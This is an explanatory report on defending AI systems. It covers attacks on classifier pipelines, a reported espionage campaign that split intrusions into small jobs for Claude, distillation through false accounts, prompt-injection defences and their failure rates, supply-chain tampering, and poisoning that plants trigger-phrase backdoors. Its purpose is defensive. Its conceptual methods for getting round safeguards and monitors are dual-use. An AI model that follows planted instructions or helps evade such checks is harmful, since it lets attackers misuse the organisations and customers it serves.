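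The best conventional attack on that pipeline succeeded on 0% of ClearHarm requests, even with 40 tries at each. An attack developed against one layer at a time succeeded on 71%, and a version developed on a substitute pipeline, without access to the target, succeeded on 33%. The 0% result therefore showed only that the pipeline could stop attacks designed for an unprotected model.

Both attack figures need qualification. The 71% comes from the best of four finalists. To save time, the researchers chose the attack behind the 33% figure by checking candidates against the target's individual layers, which a real outsider might not be able to do. The classifiers read only finished answers, and McKenzie and colleagues say this second attack would fail against one that reads the answer as it appears. But the second attack took only 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip to develop, compared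 with 507 hours for the stronger one. The team also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately.

The stronger attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this in its replies, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. The main design lesson is to reveal that information as rarely as possible. Refusals should look alike whichever layer caused them, for example by having the main model write them all. Requests should also go through every layer even after one has flagged them, so that a quick refusal does not reveal that the first layer blocked the request.

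McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their safeguard models and close relatives of those models private, because attackers can practise on a public copy. Training the safeguards on private data makes a substitute model less useful to attackers.

Some of this advice has drawbacks. An honest customer who gets a uniform refusal cannot tell which part of the request caused it. A cascade saves money by skipping the expensive classifier for most requests, but its response times might therefore reveal which requests looked suspicious.

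The last classifier reads different text in the two projects. McKenzie and colleagues showed theirs only the answer, so that wording that fooled the input classifier could not reach it directly. Cunningham and colleagues also showed theirs the question, because a disguised answer may be unreadable without it. Their results favour including the question for Anthropic's system, but they acknowledge that a developer could use both kinds of classifier. An attacker would then need an answer that looks harmless both on its own and when read with the rest of the conversation.

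### Work split across requests and accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Security testers, for example, routinely check networks for weak points.

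Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in mainly to approve major steps. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic eventually detected it because of this sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so the review of account activity came too late for those victims. Claude also made up some of its findings, including passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down, but defenders cannot rely on such errors in future attacks.

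A user's request history can help identify an attacker. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the sender is an attacker are only about 1 in 50,000, far too low to justify a refusal. If each further request of this kind is independent evidence, it doubles the odds again. The odds reach about 1 in 100 after ten requests and about 10 to 1 in favour of an attacker after twenty.

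If the attacker sends the twenty requests from twenty accounts, each account stays at 1 in 50,000 unless the developer can link the accounts. The calculation also overstates how well the defender can identify an attacker, because an honest security tester sends many such requests too, so the requests are not independent evidence.

The mass copying of Claude's answers is the clearest case of work split across accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

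A typical prompt used to copy Claude asked it to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many paying customers might also ask. The copying was recognisable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Banning accounts one by one did not stop the copying. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, mixed the copying prompts with other customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

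By September 2026 the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. ThePrint reported Anthropic's attributions as allegations.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all at once. It also limits what someone trying to copy the model can gain from an account it has missed. Claude summarises its internal reasoning before showing it, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model.

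Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI company does not store their conversations and so cannot later review an account's history. Anthropic found a platform that used this arrangement while serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity.

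The classifier blocked every exchange linked to that request, but the ban that followed was less effective. The platform's operator returned within days and was using accounts under new identities within weeks. The operator also set the platform to route prompts to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Storing more conversations would make such platforms easier to find, but it would also reduce privacy for hospitals and law firms that have good reasons not to leave records.

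### Who gets the most dangerous abilities

Even a user's full history sometimes does not show what they intend. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let most of the work through. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to vetted users.

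Developers already restrict who can use a model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model as the company's first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI initially limited advanced access to a selected group.

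OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra reflect special access called Daybreak Blue, not the default settings. The results therefore show what a vetted customer, or a thief who had taken over that customer's account, could do with the model.

Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's abilities. In the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model much weaker at hacking than its Mythos 5. It therefore gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on the earlier Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent.

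Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has looser limits for ordinary users. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies distribute, because those searches are more useful to attackers. Vetted defenders can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted.

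These restrictions can hinder legitimate work. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reported that one benchmark set off Anthropic's safety classifiers less often with Opus 5, with the rate falling from 42% to 5%. He also noted that the rule on compiled programs favours companies that keep their source code secret. Independent researchers need the exemption to check such a company's software. A vetting programme suits a large security firm better than a student or volunteer, who may have no institution to vouch for them. It can also fail people in an emergency. As thezvi understood the reports, the AI company Hugging Face had no exemption when it tried to use Claude to respond to an attack.

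There are few measurements of how long experts need to defeat the safeguards on released models. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these requests included tasks in which the model took several steps by itself.

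OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI has shown how much longer the updated safeguards would last. The six hours are also not directly comparable with the 30 hours a tester needed to find the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final classifier design, because the testers, subjects and standards of success were all different. Six hours of expert time would still be a small obstacle for a well-funded group, and once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without the same effort.

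### Models beyond the developer's reach

Almost all these layers run on the developer's servers, so people who download published weights, or obtain stolen ones, can run the model without an account, a classifier or a log. The model's trained tendency to refuse comes with the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it with further training. For example, anyone who wanted Qwen3-14B's forbidden answers could download the model and leave out the classifiers that McKenzie and colleagues had added.

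Training a model on another model's answers can have a similar effect. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not transfer to models that other companies train on Claude's output. In its own research, Anthropic found that such training could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

Strong safeguards on one model can also lead a determined user to switch to another. Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers restricted this person to two of its weakest models, which Anthropic believes gave limited help. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to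 be weaker.

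## What protects an AI agent from instructions planted in what it reads?

An AI agent, such as the bank's assistant, is a model connected to software that lets it take actions like sending emails or issuing refunds. An outsider doesn't need an account to attack it by prompt injection, just a way to put instructions where the agent will read them. Identity checks and account bans therefore do little to stop these attacks.

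Unlike in a jailbreak, the person using the agent is usually honest. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects is little help, because a request to forward a bank statement is harmful only when it comes from a stranger rather than the customer.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that someone has tricked into using its authority on their behalf. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with older attacks in which a website's software runs a stranger's text as a command. Keeping commands and data apart often prevents the older attacks, but a language model processes both as one text.

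An attacker whose planted instructions succeed gains whatever powers the agent has. A researcher at the security company Ox Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, said the agent already holds the permissions an attacker needs. Planted text can also arrive through a tampered tool, and its effects can outlast the conversation. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes attacks in which an assistant stores a false fact or instruction in its long-term memory and acts on it weeks later. So far, security researchers have demonstrated these attacks more often than criminals have used them.

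Defenders can try to stop the agent from obeying planted text, or they can limit the damage it can do if it obeys.

### Recognising planted text

Some defences change what the model reads. Spotlighting puts separators around outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks, or use a separate classifier, called a detector, to reject suspicious text. MELON runs the model twice, the second time asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model requests the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

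In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Their programs tried an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

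| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separators around outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

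Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

These figures show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and their program could see each detector's confidence score, which a real outsider usually could not. But on a selection of the tests, human attackers with only limited information about the system collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

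Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office business, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to add and stop simple attacks.

Detectors can also stop an agent from doing its job. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports AgentDojo results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Under attack, the agent completed 61% of users' tasks without a defence but only 32% with a detector. On banking tasks, the figure fell from 78% to 34%. This is probably because rejecting a suspicious document also removes the bill or email that the agent needs. Repeating the user's request raised overall completion from 61% to 70%, but adaptive attackers beat this defence almost every time.

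Training an agent on more examples of attacks does not always make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. Nasr and colleagues point out that, in image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

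OpenAI now does something similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of planted instructions that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests also used GPT-Red, so the result may be less informative about attackers with different methods.

### How well the newest agents resist

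Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on one competition with 464 participants, 13 leading models and 272,000 attempts. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

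Later models resist planted instructions better, but some have improved more than others. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
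| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Gray Swan shares its attack data with the developers, so some of the improvement on its tests may come from familiarity with similar attacks.

The ranking also depends on the test. When Anthropic tested its models as browser agents without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, which reverses the order of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the table. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but that result evidently depends on the safeguards as well as the model. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the agent will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

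Safeguards around the model vary widely in how much they help. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each scenario. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Attackers who keep trying succeed much more often than a single attempt suggests. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 98% within 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder than others. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. But VentureBeat later reported that 7.03%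 of single attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding test, and 2.09% with safeguards. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about the next model or the next set of attacks.

Developers' tests cover only part of what attackers can try. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for hijacking agents in the form companies deploy, including the software around the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

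### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The second family of defences assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several such designs. The best known is CaMeL, which separates control flow (the sequence of actions a program takes) from data flow (the information that passes between those actions).

The bank could apply the same principle to a customer who asks the assistant to refund a duplicate charge mentioned in an email:

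1. A planning model reads only the customer's request. It writes a list of steps: find the email, extract the date and amount, look for two matching charges, refund one.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns only a date and an amount.
3. Ordinary program code carries out the plan and labels the date and amount as coming from an outside email.
4. Before the refund, the code checks that both charges appear in the bank's own records and takes the destination account from those records.

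If the email contains an instruction to send the payment elsewhere, that instruction cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The email can still supply a false amount, so the code needs the labels and the final check. *CARI* names two systems, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, that attach such labels to data and enforce rules about how the data is used.

Strict separation also prevents an agent from doing some useful work. If the customer writes, "Do whatever my accountant asks in her email", the planning model cannot list the steps without reading the email. The bank could have the second model propose steps for the customer to approve, but this relies on their time and judgement. The bank could also refuse such requests, which may be easier for a bank to accept than for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant, whose customers want it to respond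 to what it finds.

A simpler method is to remove tools. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a tool filter, in which a model chooses in advance which tools a task needs, so that planted text cannot trigger any others. The filter would remove the refund tool when a customer asks only for her balance, but it gives no protection against misuse of that tool when she asks for a refund, because the task then requires it.

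Other limits apply to the environment in which the agent runs. Sandboxing restricts the files and network connections a program can use. Egress control limits what data can leave a system and where it can go. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may try, but the code repository's rules block the change, and the agent has permission only to propose code, not to deploy it. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the harm it prevents. For example, the payment system should enforce the payment limit.

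*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites one defence of this kind that requires no change to the agent and cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But spotlighting also held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to about 1% before adaptive attackers raised the figure above 95%. A better reason to trust a hard limit is that it does not depend on recognising the attack. If the payment system cannot send money to a new account, no wording in an email will change that, though a mistake in the rule or a flaw in the software could.

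### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to decide which powers to remove. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world

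Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private emails to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. Without A, the assistant reads messages only from trusted senders, so it never receives the spam. Without B, it has no private emails to forward. Without C, it can send emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

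The bank's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, opens account records and issues refunds. Under Meta's rule, it needs human approval or another reliable check before it acts. The bank could instead split the work between two sessions. The first would read the email and return a date and an amount, and the second would start fresh and handle the refund without seeing the email. The second session is safe only if the first cannot pass it anything else.

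The rule is easy to apply, but a system that satisfies it can still have weak points. An assistant that reads only friends' emails is still exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account. Meta's example of a travel assistant satisfies the rule by asking the user to confirm reservations and payments, so its safety depends on how carefully the user checks them. Meta says the rule does not cover lesser harms, such as false information in an answer, and that it supplements least privilege and other layers of defence.

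### Asking a person first

Human confirmation works only if people pay attention. When people get too many requests, they can develop approval fatigue and agree without reading them. Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail.

Suppose the bank's assistant issues 1,000 refunds a day, one of which results from a planted instruction. If staff have to approve every refund, they will be right to approve 999 of them and will soon stop checking. If the software flags only unusual refunds for approval, perhaps 20 a day, staff have time to examine each one. Attackers may then keep their refunds small enough to avoid review, so the bank also needs a limit on the total amount refunded.

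OpenAI advises that an approval request show reviewers the proposed effect, including what will change and where the data or money will go, rather than just the name of a familiar service. "Pay £80 to an account you have never used?" is easier to judge than "Allow the refund tool?" The bank's software should write this message from the payment instruction itself, because a manipulated model might describe the payment wrongly.

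Approval also cannot undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI notes that after an agent has read sensitive records, a person can stop it from sending a message, but it may still be able to disclose the records another way.

Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually take over some approvals, since background tasks are hard to interrupt. OpenAI's more cautious guide allows a second model to flag doubtful cases, but advises never relying on that check alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

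OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push users towards less supervised tools. It therefore wants operators to know which control blocked a task and what would justify an exception. McKenzie and colleagues advise hiding this information from people who may be probing a system for weaknesses. The bank can follow both pieces of advice by giving its staff the details and telling everyone else only that the request was refused.

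### A planted instruction at the bank

Suppose a criminal emails one of the bank's customers an invoice that contains a planted instruction. The customer later asks the assistant about a duplicate charge, and the assistant reads the email. The instruction might tell the assistant to issue a refund to the criminal, send out the customer's records or give her a false phone number for the bank.

| Layer | Refund to the criminal | Records sent out | False telephone number |
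|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's login | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Filter on the customer's question | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Detector on emails | May miss | May miss | May miss |
| Model's training | May miss | May miss | May miss |
| Rules in the refund tool | Stop it | No effect | No effect |
| Egress control | No effect | Stops it | No effect |

The first two layers miss the attack because the customer and her question are both genuine. The next two may catch it, but both depend on recognising the text as an attack. The refund tool's protection doesn't depend on detection, because the tool pays only the account that made the original charge. Egress control has to cover web addresses as well as messages, because an agent can leak private data by putting it in an address it visits. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones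 it has composed itself.

The refund rules matter most when an attack reaches many people. Suppose 100,000 customers receive the email, and the assistant reads every copy and obeys 0.2% of the planted instructions, the single-attempt rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. The criminal would hijack 200 conversations. If the tool could pay £5,000 to any account, the criminal could take £1 million. A £100 limit would reduce the loss to £20,000. If the tool could pay only the account that made the original charge, the criminal would get nothing, though the bank might have to reverse 200 mistaken refunds.

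The false telephone number is harder to stop. The bank could use ordinary code to remove any number or link that isn't on its approved list, but the assistant could still give bad advice that contains neither. The bank would then depend on the detector, the model's training and the customer's caution.

If the bank discovers the attack, it has to both end the assistant's task and cancel its tokens. OpenAI notes that tokens may stay valid after a task ends, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way. The bank should also check the assistant's stored memories, or the instruction could take effect again in a later conversation.

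## How can an organisation check the models, software and tools it builds on?

The bank's refund limit works only if the software enforcing it is the software the bank meant to install. Most of that software comes from outside the bank. An attacker who tampers with it before delivery doesn't have to get past the login page, the filters or the model's training.

Many organisations do not know exactly what their AI systems are built on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), includes a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. Of these respondents, 78% (about 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% (about five) reported a change of supplier because of problems with trust or compliance. The sample is too small to reveal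 much about organisations in general.

### What comes in from outside

The bank's assistant calls a hosted model. Suppose the bank also downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers to screen incoming emails for planted instructions. Between them, the two systems could use all of these components:

| Component | What tampering can do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Package (ready-made code) | Run the attacker's code and copy access keys | On installation, or when a program uses the package |
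| Container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) | Add a hidden program beside the real one | When the container starts |
| Model file | Run code on the server, or hide a backdoor in the weights | On loading for code, in use for a backdoor |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model) | Add a backdoor or weaken refusals | In use |
| Dataset | Teach a model a backdoor, or plant instructions in documents it looks up | After training, or when the model reads the document |
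| Tool server (a program that offers tools to an agent) | Copy what the agent sends, or return planted instructions | On connection and at every call |
| Agent skill (written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts) | Steer the agent or run code | When the agent reads the skill or runs its scripts |
| Hosted service | Read or alter whatever the customer sends | At any time, with nothing for the customer to install |

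Which checks can help depends on when an attack takes effect. A malicious package can steal keys during installation, so testing the finished program comes too late. A backdoor in a model's weights does nothing until it is triggered, and a scan for malicious code will not find it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanners and ordinary software security as the first line of defence against malicious code in a model file, but notes that hidden behaviour in the weights needs different methods.

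### An inventory and exact versions

A bill of materials lists every component in a system, with its version and supplier. In guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries tell organisations to keep one for their software and one for their AI. The AI version should list a model's training data sources and known limitations.

An inventory is most useful when somebody reports that a component is malicious, because the bank can look up whether it uses that version instead of searching every server. The inventory has to include indirect dependencies, which are the packages that other packages need. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It imitated a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and stole data from the computers that installed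 it. A team that had listed only PyTorch could have missed the malicious package.

However, a bill of materials can contain only what suppliers know and disclose. Plexal and GCSCC recommend it as a defence against backdoors in models, but nobody can tell from a dataset's name that a few hundred of its documents are poisoned. If someone later finds the poison, the bank can at least use the bill to work out which of its models to examine again.

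Pinning means telling the installation software to accept only one exact version of each component. The safest way to identify that version is by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash. A version number is weaker evidence, because someone who has taken over a supplier's account may be able to publish a different file under the same number.

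Pinning prevents a silent replacement, but it does not show that the original file was safe. If the bank pins a malicious release, it will install that release on every server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and repeating the same checks for each new version.

Customers of a hosted model cannot check its hash, because they never receive the file. The bank can ask for a fixed version and for notice of changes, and it can run the same tests every week. A sudden difference in the results would show that something had changed, though not why.

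### Waiting or patching

Some organisations wait a few days before installing a new release, so that others have time to discover whether it is malicious. The false PyTorch component circulated from 25 to 30 December. A team that waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided it.

But waiting also delays repairs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to keep AI software up to date with security patches, and attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw it repairs. If the losses from a malicious release and from an unpatched flaw would be about equal, waiting d days is worthwhile when:

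p × c(d) > q(d)

Here p is the chance that the new release is malicious, c(d) is the chance that somebody discovers this within d days, and q(d) is the chance that an attacker uses the unpatched flaw against the organisation during those days.

Suppose one release in 5,000 of the bank's gateway software is malicious, and others would discover 90% of such releases within a week. Waiting a week then avoids a 0.018% chance of installing one. If the release only adds a feature, waiting does little harm, so the bank should wait. If it repairs a flaw that has a 2% chance of being exploited that week, waiting is over a hundred times as risky as installing the patch. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were considerably wrong.

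The bank therefore needs a slow route for routine updates and a fast one for urgent repairs. Attackers may try to get a malicious release onto the fast route by calling it an urgent repair. Before installing an urgent release, the bank can confirm the flaw through a source other than the supplier's release notes and have an engineer compare the old and new code. It can also switch off the vulnerable feature while it checks.

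Waiting to install a new release depends on other people looking for problems in the meantime. It works best for popular packages that security companies examine as soon as they appear. It gives little protection against malicious code that stays inactive for a month, or against a release that attackers made for one customer.

### What a signature proves

A supplier signs a file digitally by using a secret key to produce a code that matches both the key and the file. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody who controlled the secret key signed these exact bytes, but not that the signer was honest, that the source code was safe or that the key had not been stolen.

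The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes the same point about datasets. Hashes and signatures confirm that the data match what the source published, but they don't detect changes made before publication. If the person who poisoned a dataset also signed it, the signature will be valid. The customer also has to know whose signature to expect, since anyone can create a key and sign a file with it.

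Build provenance is a record of how a supplier produced a file, including which source code and build system the supplier used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades these records. At build level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a developer cannot write it on a laptop. At level 3, the build service also keeps builds from interfering with one another and keeps the signing key away from the people who define the build.

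The checks protect against different kinds of tampering:

| What the attacker does | Pinned hash | Signature | Build provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a file on the download site | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Publishes a new release with a stolen upload password | Delays it | Stops it if the thief lacks the signing key | Stops it |
| Publishes a new release with a stolen signing key | Delays it | Misses it | Stops it if the record must come from the official build service |
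| Takes over the build service | Delays it | May miss it | May miss it |
| Puts malicious code or data into the official source | Delays it | Misses it | Misses it |

A pinned hash delays a malicious new release because the bank keeps the old one until somebody approves the change. In the last row, all three checks pass because the official service builds the program from the official source and the supplier signs it. All three depend on the supplier's source being trustworthy, so a dishonest supplier is a common cause of failure.

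Reproducible builds let an organisation rely less on the build service. The supplier publishes the components and instructions, and other people build the program and compare their hashes with the official copy's. If the hashes differ, somebody may have tampered with the official copy. For a large model, this would mean repeating the training, which few customers could afford.

### Opening a model file safely

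Programmers have often saved models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's program, even if nobody ever runs the model.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research that found attackers were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms, where security checks failed to flag them. These checks look for known tricks, so new ways of hiding malicious code can get past them.

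Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights as labelled numbers and contain no instructions to run, so the bank does not have to recognise malicious code in the weights file. Some loading programs also have a setting that accepts only weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says these methods rarely have significant disadvantages and should be used wherever possible. The bank still has to check for separate program files in the same download, because a safe weights file may come with unsafe code.

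A safe format leaves two problems. Attackers can hide pieces of malware in a model's weights, where antivirus software may not look, although another program has to find and reassemble the pieces before they can run. The model can also still contain a backdoor, because the format stores its weights unchanged.

Loading the model in a sandbox limits the damage from anything the checks missed. The bank can first open the file on an isolated computer that has no customer data, and record which files and network connections the model's software tries to use. Malicious code may do nothing harmful during this trial, so the sandbox's restrictions need to stay in place afterwards. The email screener only has to receive text and return a score, so the bank can block all its outgoing connections.

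Least privilege matters here too, because a package can usually read any access key available to the program that loads it. The gateway program should therefore hold only the key to the hosted model, and that key should have a spending limit. The software that installs packages should have no access to live keys.

### Tool servers and agent skills

Besides code, a tool server supplies a name and description for each tool. The agent's software passes this text to the model so that the model can choose among the tools. A malicious description can contain instructions to include a customer's records in every request, or to use this tool instead of a legitimate one. This is a prompt injection in which the planted text comes from a supplier the bank has approved.

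Natanzi and Tang include tool manifests, the files that describe a server's tools, among the things a supply-chain attacker can alter. A code scanner may find nothing wrong with an altered manifest, because the harmful part is an English sentence. Pinning the program to a fixed version does not always help either, because a supplier that runs the tool server on its own computers can change a description after the organisation has approved it.

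Agent skills are harder to screen because their purpose is to give the agent instructions. A detector that flags any instruction to the model would reject every skill, so a reviewer has to judge whether each instruction fits the skill's purpose. An instruction to read the user's saved passwords has no place in a skill for formatting spreadsheets, but an instruction to upload a finished report could be useful or malicious.

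The bank can store a copy of each description and skill when it approves them, and block the tool if the text later changes. For a tool it uses often, it can replace the supplier's description with its own. It can also restrict what the agent sends. A currency converter, for example, needs only an amount and two currency codes, so the bank's software can reject any request that contains more than a number and two three-letter codes. That leaves very little room for a malicious description to make the agent leak a customer's records.

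If the model reads text from the currency converter and the refund tool in the same session, the converter's text can still influence how the model uses the refund tool. The converter therefore needs a separate session, as reading emails does.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public internet, so an attacker may only have to publish some documents there. Researchers once assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

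*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The models learned from these documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

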